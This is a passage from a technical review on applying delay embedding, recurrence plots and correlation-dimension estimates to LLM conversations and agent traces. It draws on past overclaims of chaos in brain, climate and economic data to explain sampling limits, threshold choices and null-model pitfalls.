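The theorem requires deterministic dynamics, and only greedy decoding comes close. At ordinary temperatures, replies are sampled randomly, so past measurements can't determine the next one, however many there are. The rule that takes each state to the next must also be invertible. It isn't when software drops old text or replaces it with a summary, because different states can then lead to the same next state.

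Stationarity means that the rule and the long-run statistics stay the same throughout the recording. A fixed model with a fixed prompt follows a fixed rule, but a user's rule changes when their aims change. Even with a fixed rule, the whole record is transient while the transcript is still growing.

The condition of finite, smooth dimension is hard to apply usefully to text. Transcripts are separate points, and a finite set of points has dimension 0, so the formula requires only one measurement. This is correct, since one number that encodes the whole transcript does identify it, but it is useless. A useful value of d would have to come from a smooth surface that approximates the data, and whether such a surface exists is an empirical question.

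The measurement must also be generic, which rules out some natural choices. In Lorenz's equations, reversing the signs of x and y leaves the behaviour of z unchanged, so no number of past values of z can distinguish a state from its mirror image. Reply length may have the same weakness, since two conversations on different subjects can have the same sequence of lengths.

Seven delays are enough only if d is at most 3. Each reconstructed point is a list of values from seven consecutive turns, so a conversation of 30 turns yields 30 − 6 = 24 points. Using every second turn instead leaves 18. Cutting each of the seven axes in half divides the space into 128 boxes, and with 24 points at least 104 of them must be empty. The 24 points are also not independent, because neighbouring lists share six of their seven values and at most four lists have none in common. This is far too little data to estimate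 a dimension. An experimenter can pool many conversations, provided that they all follow the same rule and no list runs from one conversation into the next.

Clustering the lists does not solve the shortage. *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* (2025) cites Keogh and Lin's finding that k-means on such lists often gives very different centres from one random start to another.

### Many measurements and random inputs

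Deyle and Sugihara (2011), in *Generalized Theorems for Nonlinear State Space Reconstruction*, extended the theorem to several measurements made in parallel. *Causal‐Guided Ultra‐Long‐Term Time Series Forecasting Via Anticipated Covariates* gives the condition for k numbers at each of m times as k·m > 2d, where d is the attractor's dimension. A text embedding of 1,536 numbers from a single turn satisfies this inequality for any d up to 767, but it may still fail to distinguish two states because all the numbers come from the same text. If two different states end in the same reply, their embeddings are identical, and only measurements of other turns can tell the states apart.

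Randomness is harder to handle. Jaroslav Stark and colleagues proved versions of the theorem for systems with random inputs, but *From the Stochastic Embedding Sufficiency Theorem to a Superspace Diffusion Framework* (2026) describes these as existence results that provide no practical method of reconstruction and no way to find the necessary number of delays from data. In the version for random forcing, the map from states to lists depends on the sequence of random inputs. Someone running an open model can record these inputs, which are the random numbers that select the tokens, but someone with only the transcripts cannot.

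*Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (Ohkubo, 2026) argues that in a random system, a delay list recovers averages over possible futures, such as their mean and spread, instead of a single future. In the halving rule with noise, a run at 4 has an expected next value of 3 if the noise averages zero. Adding older values of x to the list doesn't narrow the spread around 3. Ohkubo presents part of the argument as a heuristic, not a proof.

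Most conversation experiments also do not need delay embedding to recover a hidden state, because an experimenter who controls the loop already has the whole transcript. The experimenter still lacks a short description of the transcript that predicts what comes next. Past replies can help with that, but Takens' theorem does not guarantee that they will, so this needs testing on new runs.

### Checks to report

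Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model shows which results depend on the first. Kaplanski tried three models and measured how often a run was in nearly the same place at two different turns. The rates were 0.289, 0.304 and 0.096 for loops that continue a text, and 0.875, 0.711 and 0.783 for loops that paraphrase it. Paraphrasing loops had the higher rate under all three models, but the rate for continuation varied threefold. The two models that gave similar continuation rates come from the same company, so the second model should come from a different one.

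Studies should also report results for several observables, including at least one whose successive values share no text. In one of Kaplanski's experiments, a 400-token insertion moved some runs to a new cluster, where they also finished. This happened in 16 percent of cases when measured with the 4,000-character window and 27 percent when measured with the latest reply alone.

A study that presents a PCA plot should report how much of the variance the plot captures and repeat its distance measurements in the full space. Running a random walk of the same length through the same steps shows how much of the pattern comes from the method. Kaplanski also draws plots with t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together, but takes no measurements from them because the distances between far-apart points are unreliable.

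Finally, the analyst should fix the clusters before examining the runs that test the claim. When Kaplanski extended some loops from 30 steps to 80, he assigned the new points to the clusters from the original 30 steps. Fitting new clusters to the longer runs would have moved the boundaries, and a run could have changed cluster for that reason alone.

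## Recurrence plots and recurrence statistics

A recurrence plot is a grid that shows when a run came back to somewhere it had been before. An analyst takes the points x(1), x(2), …, x(N) that represent the turns of a conversation, measures the distance between every pair, and marks the pairs that lie within a chosen threshold ε. The result is the recurrence matrix:

R(i, j) = 1 if the distance between x(i) and x(j) is at most ε, and 0 otherwise.

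The grid is two-dimensional no matter how many numbers describe each turn, so the analyst can use distances in the full embedding space instead of projecting it onto two directions. The main diagonal is filled because every point is at distance 0 from itself, and the grid is symmetric about that diagonal.

Eckmann and two colleagues named the recurrence plot in 1987 and presented it as a way to look at physical systems. In *Historical Review of Recurrence Plots*, Marwan (2017) notes that researchers in other fields had other names for the same grid, such as "similarity matrix" and "dot plot". A 1993 program that Marwan cites searched for repetition in millions of lines of text and code.

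### Reading the grid

For turns that carry a label instead of a list of numbers, Coco, Mønster and colleagues (2020), in *Unidimensional and Multidimensional Methods for Recurrence Quantification Analysis with crqa*, count two turns as recurrent if their labels are identical. Suppose an analyst labels each turn of a short conversation as a question (Q), an answer (A) or thanks (T), and gets Q A T Q A T T T. The grid is then:

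| | 1 Q | 2 A | 3 T | 4 Q | 5 A | 6 T | 7 T | 8 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Q | ● | | | ● | | | | |
| 2 A | | ● | | | ● | | | |
| 3 T | | | ● | | | ● | ● | ● |
| 4 Q | ● | | | ● | | | | |
| 5 A | | ● | | | ● | | | |
| 6 T | | | ● | | | ● | ● | ● |
| 7 T | | | ● | | | ● | ● | ● |
| 8 T | | | ● | | | ● | ● | ● |

A diagonal line of three dots starts in row 1, column 4, because turns 4 to 6 repeat turns 1 to 3 in the same order. In general, a line parallel to the main diagonal marks a stretch of the run that follows the same course as an earlier one.

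Column 3 contains a vertical line in rows 6 to 8 because turn 3 matches each of those turns. Vertical lines appear where a run stands still or moves so slowly that several successive points lie close to one earlier or later point. The filled block at the bottom right shows the run staying in one region for three consecutive turns of thanks. A block away from the main diagonal would mean the run had stayed in the same region on two separate occasions.

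Longer runs also show larger-scale patterns. Empty bands indicate abrupt changes, according to *Nonlinear methods to quantify Movement Variability in Human-Humanoid Interaction Activities* (2018). Fading towards the two corners farthest from the main diagonal usually indicates drift, as *Chaos in computer performance* explains, because those corners compare the earliest points with the latest. A run that wanders for ten turns and then settles produces a nearly empty margin for the first ten turns and a filled block for the rest.

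### Four statistics

The recurrence rate is the share of cells that contain a dot. Coco and colleagues count the whole grid, which gives 24/64 = 0.375 for the example. Many analysts leave out the main diagonal because it compares each item with itself, so its cells always contain dots. Without the diagonal, 8 of the 28 distinct pairs recur, a rate of 0.29.

Determinism is the share of recurrent pairs that lie on diagonal lines of at least a minimum length, here two. Of the eight recurrent pairs, three form the line described above. Two more (turns 6 and 7, and turns 7 and 8) form a line next to the main diagonal. The other three are not on any line, so determinism is 5/8 = 0.625.

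Laminarity is the share of dots that lie on vertical lines. In the full grid, columns 3, 6, 7 and 8 each contain a vertical line of three dots, so 12 of the 24 dots lie on vertical lines and the laminarity is 0.5. The trapping time is the mean length of these lines, which here is three turns. *Recurrence Plot Based Measures of Complexity* introduced laminarity for heartbeat data, where the rhythm can hold steady for a while before it changes.

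Diagonal entropy measures how varied the lengths of the diagonal lines are. If p(l) is the share of lines that have length l, the entropy is −Σ p(l) ln p(l). The example has one line of length 3 and one of length 2, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If all lines had the same length, it would be 0. For labelled data that mostly stay in one category and then switch, Coco and colleagues prefer a version based on the areas of rectangular blocks.

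When the analyst counts all pairs, the recurrence rate depends only on which points a run visited and how often, so reordering the run can change its determinism but not its rate. For example, the sequence T Q A T T A Q T contains the same eight labels as the earlier example, so its rate is still 0.29, but no two of its recurrent pairs are neighbours on a diagonal, so its determinism is 0. A high rate therefore shows that a run visited a narrow range of points, while evidence about the order of events has to come from the lines in the plot.

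The recurrence statistic called "determinism" does not establish that a process is deterministic. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, describes a process that adds random noise at every step and still has a determinism of 0.6, because each value also depends on the three before it. Marwan adds that only periodic behaviour and pure noise can be recognised with any certainty by looking at a plot. This is a problem for researchers who offer such plots as evidence of chaos in models that reason in steps.

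### Threshold, minimum length and Theiler window

If ε is too small, almost nothing recurs, and if it is too large, almost everything does. Marwan lists several rules of thumb, including a few percent of the largest distance in the data and the value that gives a recurrence rate of about 1 percent, but concludes that the right choice depends on the question.

A threshold set as a fraction of the largest distance works badly when points have many dimensions. Krämer, Donner and colleagues (2018), in *Dimension-scalable recurrence threshold estimation*, show that distances between points become more alike as dimensions are added. With m independent numbers per point, the spread of the distances relative to their average shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so going from 15 numbers to 1,500 cuts it to a tenth. Hardly any pairs are then much closer than average, and the plot is nearly blank. Krämer and colleagues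 recommend setting ε at a fixed percentile of all the distances, which means choosing the recurrence rate in advance. They studied delay embeddings, but text embeddings also have many dimensions and should raise the same difficulty.

This makes plots comparable across dimensions, but it also guarantees that some pairs count as recurrences. A conversation of 30 turns has 435 pairs, and a rate of 0.1 marks the closest 43 or so even if all the replies are unrelated. The threshold is also stricter for a repetitive text than for a varied one. Kaplanski reported that paraphrasing loops returned to the same place more often than continuation loops, a comparison that requires letting the rate vary between them.

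The minimum line length matters most when lines can form by chance. Suppose turns are independent and any two recur with probability p. A recurrent pair stands alone if neither of its neighbours on the diagonal recurs, which happens with probability (1 − p)². With a minimum length of two, determinism is therefore 1 − (1 − p)² on average, or 0.19 for p = 0.1 and 0.51 for p = 0.3. With a minimum of three, the value for p = 0.1 falls to 0.028. A determinism of 0.5 could be well above chance or about what chance would produce, depending on the minimum length and recurrence threshold that the analyst chose.

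A Theiler window excludes pairs of points that are close in time. Successive points on a smooth trajectory are close simply because little time has passed, and without the window they form long lines beside the main diagonal. In the example, excluding adjacent turns removes the line formed by turns 6, 7 and 8. Six of the remaining 21 pairs recur, so the rate stays at 0.29, but determinism falls from 0.625 to 0.5. Delay lists and overlapping text windows need a wider exclusion because neighbouring points share part of their content. The shared content also stretches a single chance match into a line, even far from the main diagonal. Marwan found a line of 17 points in pure noise after a delay embedding with six values per point.

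### Trends, random wandering and templates

A steady trend can produce a determinism of 1 even though the run never returns to an earlier length. If replies grow by 50 words a turn for 30 turns and ε is 100 words, each reply matches only those one or two turns away. That makes 57 recurrent pairs out of 435, all on long diagonal lines. Excluding pairs up to three turns apart removes all these matches. But if the analyst then fixes the recurrence rate near 0.1, ε has to increase until replies four turns apart count as recurrent, and determinism returns to 1. The trend is visible in the plot as empty corners away from the main diagonal, so the plot should accompany the statistics.

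Random wandering can look like a series of distinct phases. Marwan simulated 1,000 steps of the process x(t) = 0.95·x(t−1) + 0.05·x(t−2) + noise and computed determinism separately for each quarter. With a recurrence rate of 0.10 in every quarter, determinism was 0.62, 0.74, 0.48 and 0.79, although the rule never changed. The process wanders like a random walk because its two coefficients add up to 1, though Marwan calls it stationary. An analyst who saw such numbers in a conversation might report that the model had entered a new regime.

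Templates are a problem specific to text. Suppose a model writes an overview, a scene and a reflection in that order in every round, and texts of the same type get similar embeddings because they share headings and format. Every third diagonal of the recurrence plot is then full. The recurrence rate is about one third and determinism is 1, even if the story moves to a new planet each round. If the system prompt asked for this format, the recurrence plot mostly reflects the prompt. If the model invented the format and settled into it, the repetition is part of the system's behaviour, but we learn little from it about the subject of the text. An analyst can separate form from subject by removing the headings, or by comparing scenes only with scenes.

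### A writing system with three agents

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, used recurrence statistics to ask whether a group of agents could sustain themes for longer than any of its records lasted. Three agents worked in cycles, with no memory from one cycle to the next. They could send each other messages and write to a shared store, but the software gradually corrupted the stored letters and digits and deleted each entry after about 16 cycles. Their instructions were to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work. Five of the ten 100-cycle runs used one copy each of Claude, Kimi and Gemini, and the other five used two copies of Kimi and one of Gemini.

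For each run, Jones and Hauert joined everything written to the store into one text of 75,000 to 149,000 words, split it into 1,000-character chunks, and computed an embedding for each chunk. They fixed the recurrence rate at 0.1 and used a Theiler window of 3 and a minimum line length of 2.

They first compared the runs with human books from Project Gutenberg, both popular and obscure, using blocks of 500 consecutive chunks. The agents' texts had higher determinism and diagonal entropy than the books, and their longest diagonal lines were much longer. This comparison does not test whether the values exceed chance. The texts also differ in more than who wrote them, because the joined output of a run includes notes, summaries and successive rewrites of the same entry, while a novel contains its final wording once. Jones and Hauert tried to get single models to write texts of similar length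 for comparison, but the models stopped early or fell into repetitive loops.

Their second analysis did use a null model. For each delay (a fixed number of chunks separating a pair), they computed determinism and diagonal entropy and compared them with the values from 100 shuffled copies of the text. They then summed the combined scores for delays longer than 15 cycles. The total was positive in all ten runs, ranging from 35.6 to 194.1, which they took as evidence of coherence beyond the lifetime of the stored text.

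Shuffling individual chunks is too weak a null for that conclusion. Suppose a writer picks one of ten topics at random, spends exactly two chunks on it, and then picks again independently of earlier choices. Any two distant chunks share a topic with probability 0.1. At every even delay, however long, matches come in pairs, because the two chunks from one pick line up with the two chunks from a later pick. Determinism at those delays is 1, compared with about 0.19 after shuffling. The writer would therefore pass the test at a delay of 500 chunks with a memory of only two chunks. Real text also stays on a subject for several paragraphs, and shuffling destroys that short-range continuity along with any long-range structure. Jones and Hauert also counted only delays with at least five diagonal lines, which favours delays at which the run happened to repeat itself.

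Templates may also have contributed. In four runs, the agents organised their output by cycle number and used recurring types of entry, such as an overview, a scene and a reflection. However, the scores of these runs (47.0 to 194.1) largely overlap with those of the other six (35.6 to 168.8), so templates do not explain the differences between runs.

The vocabulary is better evidence of long memory. Jones and Hauert looked for invented names and phrases that occurred in only one run, and found some that stayed in use for 20 cycles or more without a gap of over ten cycles. Since the software deleted entries after about 16 cycles, the agents must have kept copying these terms into new entries. A general habit of the model is less likely to explain these terms, because no other run produced them.

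### Coding agents and web agents

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, applied the same statistics to records of agents at work. They replaced each step with a label for the type of action, such as "edit" or "search", and tested whether recurrence predicted that a run would fail. They measured how well each statistic predicted failure by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher value of the statistic than a randomly chosen successful one, and is 0.5 for a predictor no better than chance.

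| Dataset | Type of task | Recurrence rate | Determinism | Diagonal entropy | Mean loops, failed / successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Coding | 0.695 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 54.8 / 25.3 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 0.662 | 0.643 | 0.599 | 60.7 / 43.6 |
| AgentNet | Desktop use | 0.548 | 0.487 | 0.474 | 21.0 / 28.1 |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 0.416 | 0.402 | 0.406 | 6.4 / 9.9 |
| GUI-Odyssey | Moving between apps | 0.223 | 0.296 | 0.306 | 9.1 / 12.0 |

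On web and app tasks the relationship reverses, though Cho and colleagues describe the measures as weaker there. An AUROC of 0.223 means that in about 78 percent of pairs of one successful and one failed run, the successful run has the higher recurrence rate, a stronger separation than in either coding dataset. Going back to an earlier type of action often accompanies failure in coding and success in navigation, where they think it reflects productive exploration. The statistic therefore cannot serve as a general sign that an agent is stuck. The labels are also coarse, so an agent that edits 20 different files in turn looks as repetitive as one that makes the same failed edit 20 times.

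Cho and colleagues did not compare the recurrence measures with shuffled or otherwise randomised sequences, so the only reference point is the chance level of 0.5. Run length alone scored 0.659 on SWE-agent, which makes it a tougher comparison. The recurrence measures scored only about 0.04 higher, and some of them, such as the longest diagonal line, tend to grow with run length anyway.

Task difficulty could account for part of the rest. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that when researchers pool runs from many tasks, a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the link between length and failure changed direction once they controlled for difficulty. Comparing repeated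 attempts at the same task would be a fairer test. Even then, the result would only be predictive. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) states the same limit for its finding that models which repeat an output while revising are less likely to recover later.

### Revisiting, dwelling and cycling

For a given observable and threshold, a recurrence plot can show whether a run revisited a region, how long it stayed there, and whether it passed through several regions in a repeating order. For example, an "attractor cycle" of two alternating paraphrases would fill every second diagonal once the alternation began.

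One run has only one starting point, so its plot cannot show a basin. Coco and colleagues describe an extension, the cross-recurrence plot, which compares each turn of one run with each turn of another. If two conversations with different openings converge, the early part of this grid is empty and the late corner is filled. That supports the claim that runs reach the same region from different starts, although mapping a basin requires many more than two runs. The same grid can compare the two speakers in one dialogue and show that one tends to repeat the other's themes a turn later. Coco and colleagues warn against interpreting such a lag as cause and effect.

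A recurrence plot of an undisturbed run can't show whether the run would return after a disturbance. For example, a run that starts at 2 stays there under both x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 1 and x(t+1) = 2·x(t) − 2. The two recurrence plots are identical, with a dot in every cell, but only the first rule brings the run back after a push. Random sampling gives a conversation small pushes, so a long stay in one region is some evidence that the conversation recovers from them, though a slow random walk can also stay in one region for a long time with nothing pulling it back.

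## How chaos was overclaimed in brain, climate and economic data

During the 1980s, researchers reported strange attractors in brain recordings, climate records, epidemics and the X-rays of a distant star. Their usual evidence was a low correlation dimension, which estimates a set's dimension from how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows as that distance increases. Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published the standard way to compute it in 1983. In *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, Grassberger (2007) judged a large fraction of the literature questionable. He explained that the algorithm is so easy to program that authors underestimated its problems.

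### From pairs of points to a dimension

The calculation uses the same distances as a recurrence plot. The correlation sum C(r) is the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than r:

C(r) = (number of pairs closer than r) / (N(N − 1)/2),

where N is the number of points. This is the recurrence rate at threshold r, without the main diagonal. A recurrence plot uses one threshold, while the Grassberger–Procaccia algorithm measures how the rate changes as the threshold shrinks.

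If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling r doubles the number of neighbours each point has. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. In general C(r) grows as r^D, where D is the dimension, so plotting log C(r) against log r gives a line with slope D. On a strange attractor the slope is usually not a whole number. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, obtained 1.215 from 8,192 points of the Hénon map, a standard example of chaos with two variables. When they summed the outputs of four independent copies, the estimate rose to 4.81, about four times as high. This is why researchers treated the dimension as a rough count of the independent quantities in a system.

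If only one quantity was recorded, the analyst makes each point a delay list of m successive values and repeats the calculation for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Independent random numbers fill a space of any dimension, so their slope keeps rising with m. An attractor's dimension, D, does not depend on the number of axes, so its slope rises at first and then levels off at D. A slope that levelled off at 2.3, for example, suggested that a deterministic rule with only a few variables had produced an erratic recording.

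According to the theory, a low-dimensional strange attractor produces a low, level slope. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992) point out in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* that some researchers reversed this and took the level slope as proof of the attractor. That inference fails because several other things also produce such a slope.

Reading the slope also takes judgement, because the graph is straight over only part of its range. Researchers usually select that part by hand, and *Towards automated extraction and characterization of scaling regions in dynamical systems* (2021) warns that the choice is subjective and open to confirmation bias.

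### The climatic attractor

Isotopes in deep-sea sediment preserve a record of the climate over the past million years. Nicolis and Nicolis (1984), in *Is there a climatic attractor?*, argued that such a record is enough to determine key properties of the climate as a dynamical system, and reported a low-dimensional attractor.

Grassberger replied in 1986 by showing, as Theiler and colleagues recount, that an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process could reproduce the reported dimension. This process has one variable and is not chaotic. Each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a constant and fresh noise. The halving rule with added noise is an example if the noise follows a bell curve. Critics also objected that the sediment record contained too few points.

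Edward Lorenz, who devised the convection equations, saw no reason in 1991 to expect a low-dimensional attractor in the climate as a whole. He argued, as Provenzale and colleagues report, that a large system may consist of many weakly coupled parts. An analyst who measures one variable may then be estimating the dimension of only one part. The length of a chatbot's replies could be such a part, with its own regular behaviour and little connection to the subject of the conversation.

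### The electroencephalogram

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) reanalysed single-electrode recordings from healthy people that had seemed to show low-dimensional behaviour. They repeated the calculation with a version of the algorithm less sensitive to autocorrelation, the resemblance between a signal and itself a short time later. They also compared the recordings with surrogate data, here random series with the same linear correlations.

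Theiler and Rapp's results suggested that the low correlation dimension of the brain recordings came from autocorrelation in an oversampled signal, one recorded much faster than it changed. Filtered noise might describe the data better. The correlation dimension was also poor at distinguishing rest from mental activity. Theiler and Rapp left open the possibility that other measures, or several electrodes together, would reveal structure they had missed.

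Oversampling can hide real chaos as well as create false evidence of it. Theiler and colleagues showed this with the Mackey–Glass equation, a chaotic system whose correlation dimension is about 3 at the settings they used. They took 4,096 readings at intervals of 0.1 time units and built delay lists from adjacent readings. The slope levelled off below 2 for both the chaotic system and surrogate data with no chaos. When they instead took readings 3 time units apart and ignored pairs of points within 100 readings of each other, the slope levelled off for the chaotic system and differed clearly from the surrogates' slope.

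### Why nearness in time looks like a low dimension

Suppose a signal moves smoothly and covers a distance v between readings. The readings up to r/v steps before and after any point lie within r of it, and their number is proportional to r. If the record is too short for the signal to return to the same place, these are the only close neighbours, so the slope is 1 whatever system produced the signal.

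Noise can produce other values in the same way. Suppose the typical distance between two points n steps apart grows as n^H. Points within r of each other are then up to about r^(1/H) steps apart, so the slope is 1/H. Smooth motion has H = 1, which gives a slope of 1. The typical distance in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so H = 1/2 and the slope is 2.

Osborne and Provenzale showed in 1989 that a whole family of random signals behaves like this. They built coloured noise, in which slow waves are stronger than fast ones, by adding waves with random starting points. If the power at frequency f is proportional to f^(−α), with α between 1 and 3, then α = 2H + 1 and the slope levels off at

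1/H = 2/(α − 1).

The dimension appears to be 4 for α = 1.5, 2 for α = 2 and 1.33 for α = 2.5, although none of these signals comes from a low-dimensional system. Theiler (1990) notes that the effect is a basic property of power-law noise, so collecting more data does not remove it.

Coloured noise of this kind keeps wandering, so it was still possible that signals with steady statistics would not be mistaken for chaos. Provenzale and colleagues therefore tested two random processes with steady statistics, one linear and one nonlinear. Each series had 4,000 points but lasted only about 15 times as long as its values stayed correlated. The slopes for both levelled off at about 2.5. Longer series gave higher estimates, as they should for noise, but the estimates rose slowly, and researchers studying natural systems often cannot extend their records.

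A Theiler window, which leaves out pairs of points that are close in time, can solve the problem for an oversampled chaotic signal. It does not help if the signal never returns to earlier states, because points are then close only when they are close in time. Grassberger recommends plotting all close pairs against the number of steps between them. If the run returns to earlier states, close pairs occur at every time separation, in proportion to the number of pairs available there. If they cluster at short separations, the estimate gives little information about an attractor.

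### Trends, jumps and filters

Grassberger's plot also shows when a series is non-stationary. In a series with a strong trend, points are close in value mainly because they are close in time, and Grassberger lists ignoring this as one of the most common causes of false claims. If replies grew by 50 words a turn, the slope would be near 1 for this reason.

Sudden jumps cause a different error. Provenzale and colleagues took independent random numbers between −1 and 1 and added jumps of about 10 units, alternately up and down, at random times. At large distances, the slope levelled off at 2.7. Other researchers had seen a similar pattern in the X-rays of the star Hercules X-1 and attributed the large fluctuations to low-dimensional chaos. A conversation that switches at random between two subjects, with unpredictable wording on each, could produce the same pattern.

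Filtering a signal can raise or lower its estimated dimension. Averaging neighbouring values of pure noise makes them more alike, which lowers the estimate. But Theiler warns that filtering out the fast fluctuations in a chaotic signal can raise it. Some EEG researchers kept only one frequency band, such as the alpha rhythm between 8 and 12 cycles per second, and looked for chaos in it. Müller-Gerking, Martinerie and colleagues (1996), in *Detecting non-linearities in neuro-electrical signals*, argue that this can never work, because nonlinearity shows up in the relations between frequencies and the filter removes those outside the band.

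### How many points a dimension needs

A record of N points contains about N²/2 pairs. Suppose the analyst measures the slope over a tenfold range of distances. If the set has dimension D, reducing r to a tenth reduces the number of close pairs by a factor of 10^D. At least one pair must remain at the smallest distance, so N²/2 must be at least 10^D. Taking logarithms, and ignoring a term of 0.3 that comes from the factor of two, gives

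D ≤ 2·log₁₀ N.

Researchers attribute this limit to *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1992). It caps the dimension the calculation can produce, so even a system with fifty independent variables would appear to have a dimension below the limit.

| Number of points | 2·log₁₀ N |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 |
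| 4,096 | 7.2 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 |

For a conversation of 30 turns, the limit on the measurable dimension is about 3, so a reported dimension of 2.5 is no evidence that the conversation has few degrees of freedom. Even 3 is too high, because it assumes a single pair of turns at the smallest distance, and one pair cannot determine a slope. The conversation has 435 pairs, so requiring ten at the smallest distance lowers the limit to log₁₀(435/10), or about 1.6.

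Theiler suggests that a reasonable estimate needs roughly ten times as many points for each additional dimension, compared with about 3.2 times under the bare limit. A conversation of 1,000 turns would then support estimates of dimension only up to about 3, instead of 6. Theiler offers the tenfold figure only as a rule of thumb from experience and says more experience is needed.

### Markets, hearts and epidemics

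In economics, it was often difficult to tell chaos from other kinds of nonlinearity. Suppose the size of tomorrow's price change depends on the size of today's, but a fair coin toss determines whether the price goes up or down. Large changes then come in clusters, so the changes are not independent and no linear model describes them fully. But past changes do not help predict the direction, and no deterministic rule produces the series. Theiler and colleagues note that economists favour models of this type, in which the past affects the variance but not the mean.

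In a 1989 analysis of stock returns, Scheinkman and LeBaron compared the real series with shuffled copies. Such a comparison can show that the order matters, but it can't establish chaos, because shuffling destroys clusters of large price changes as well as deterministic patterns. Economists also used the correlation sum to build a formal test of independence, known as the BDS test after Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman. Provenzale and colleagues expected this test to detect nonlinearity in their nonlinear noise, which has no low-dimensional attractor, so a positive result would not show that a series is chaotic.

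Theiler and colleagues list similar disputes in medicine and ecology. In 1990 Kaplan and Cohen argued that chaos was not a useful description of fibrillation, a disordered heart rhythm, because random series with the same frequencies gave similar dimensions. Ellner's 1991 review of ecological data found that various plausible alternatives might explain measles and chickenpox records that others had called chaotic. If a random model also fits, the fitted dimension is no longer evidence of chaos, although this does not rule out chaos in these populations.

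### Where the evidence held up

Some claims of chaos passed these tests. Theiler and colleagues examined 2,048 readings from a laboratory experiment on convection (the circulation of a heated fluid) in a mixture of two forms of helium. The slope levelled off at about 3.8, far from the values for surrogate data and well below the limit of 6.6 for that many points. Nonlinear forecasts of the readings were also more accurate than linear ones. Theiler and colleagues acknowledged that the exact figure of 3.8 might be an artefact, though not one of autocorrelation.

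According to Provenzale and colleagues, the most convincing cases come from carefully controlled experiments with little spatial complexity. The experimenters could also adjust a control parameter and see how the behaviour changed, which is impossible with a natural record such as a sediment core.

EEG research found nonlinearity without establishing chaos. In *Indications of nonlinear deterministic and finite-dimensional structures in time series*, Andrzejak, Lehnertz and colleagues (2001) took 100 segments of 23.6 seconds from each of five kinds of recording. They compared each segment with 39 surrogates and counted it as a departure from linear noise if a nonlinear forecast was more accurate for that segment than for any surrogate. By chance, this would happen in about 2.5 of every 100 segments. They also tried to estimate a dimension for each segment, and discarded any value above 7.2,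 the limit for 4,096 data points.

| Recording | Segments easier to predict than all 39 surrogates | Segments with a usable dimension estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers, eyes open | 4 | 0 |
| Healthy volunteers, eyes closed | 9 | 0 |
| Epilepsy patients between seizures, opposite side of the brain | 14 | 7 |
| Epilepsy patients between seizures, region where seizures start | 37 | 27 |
| Epilepsy patients during seizures | 89 | 76 |

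In the third row, the surrogates produced a usable dimension estimate just as often as the real recordings, so those seven estimates mean little. Recordings made during seizures produced 76 estimates, compared with 5 from an equal number of surrogates. Even so, Andrzejak and colleagues saw no indication of chaos. They cautioned that changes in the signal's statistics during a segment could have caused some of the departures, although they had screened for them.

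Recordings from closer to the neurons also gave little support for chaos. Müller-Gerking and colleagues recorded from the visual systems of awake cats and pigeons with microelectrodes and selected periods when neighbouring neurons fired in synchrony. They found only weak traces of nonlinearity, which appeared or disappeared depending on the analysis settings, and concluded that low-dimensional chaos was unlikely in the brain.

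The correlation sum proved more useful for comparing states than for counting variables. Grassberger calls dimension estimates from EEG usually misleading, but notes that the sum at small distances rises during sleep, under narcotic drugs and during epileptic seizures. In climate research, *Dynamical proxies of North Atlantic predictability and extremes* similarly computes a separate dimension for each day's pressure map and measures how long the weather stays near that pattern. Researchers can use these numbers to distinguish one day from another even if nobody knows how many variables drive the climate.

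### The same errors in conversations

Most experiments on AI conversations have even shorter records than the disputed studies, but researchers can run more conversations, whereas climate researchers have only one observed trajectory. Suppose a researcher runs 100 conversations and uses turns 21 to 30 from each, giving 1,000 points. Counting only pairs from different conversations leaves 495,000 pairs, and none of them is close merely because little time has passed between the two points. The pairs can still be close because the conversations shared a prompt, so the researcher needs to vary the prompts too.

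Provenzale and colleagues use such pooling as a test. Combining five runs of Lorenz's equations gave about the same dimension as one run of the same total length, whereas combining five runs of their nonlinear noise raised the estimate. The test requires all runs to start in the same basin. If half of a set of conversations end in one tight cluster and half in another, C(r) stays near one half for every r between the width of a cluster and the gap between the two. The slope over that range is close to 0 because of the gap, and it does not measure the dimension of either cluster.

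Oversampling is easy to avoid in a conversation, because each turn is a natural step to sample. It can still happen if the analyst computes an embedding after every token or uses overlapping windows of text as Kaplanski did. Random changes of topic are a harder problem, because the conversation's path in the embedding space can then resemble a random walk and give a slope of 2.

EEG researchers had to infer from the signal whether its fluctuations were noise, but the randomness in a conversation is known to come from token sampling. A low correlation dimension therefore cannot show that a sampled conversation is deterministic. The researcher can lower the sampling temperature step by step and see which features of the behaviour remain under greedy decoding.

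A correlation dimension computed from undisturbed runs, like a recurrence plot, does not test whether the system is stable. With AI conversations, researchers can run that test by inserting a new sentence into half of a set of otherwise identical conversations, an experiment that is impossible for the climate of the past million years.

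## Surrogate-data tests and the choice of null hypothesis

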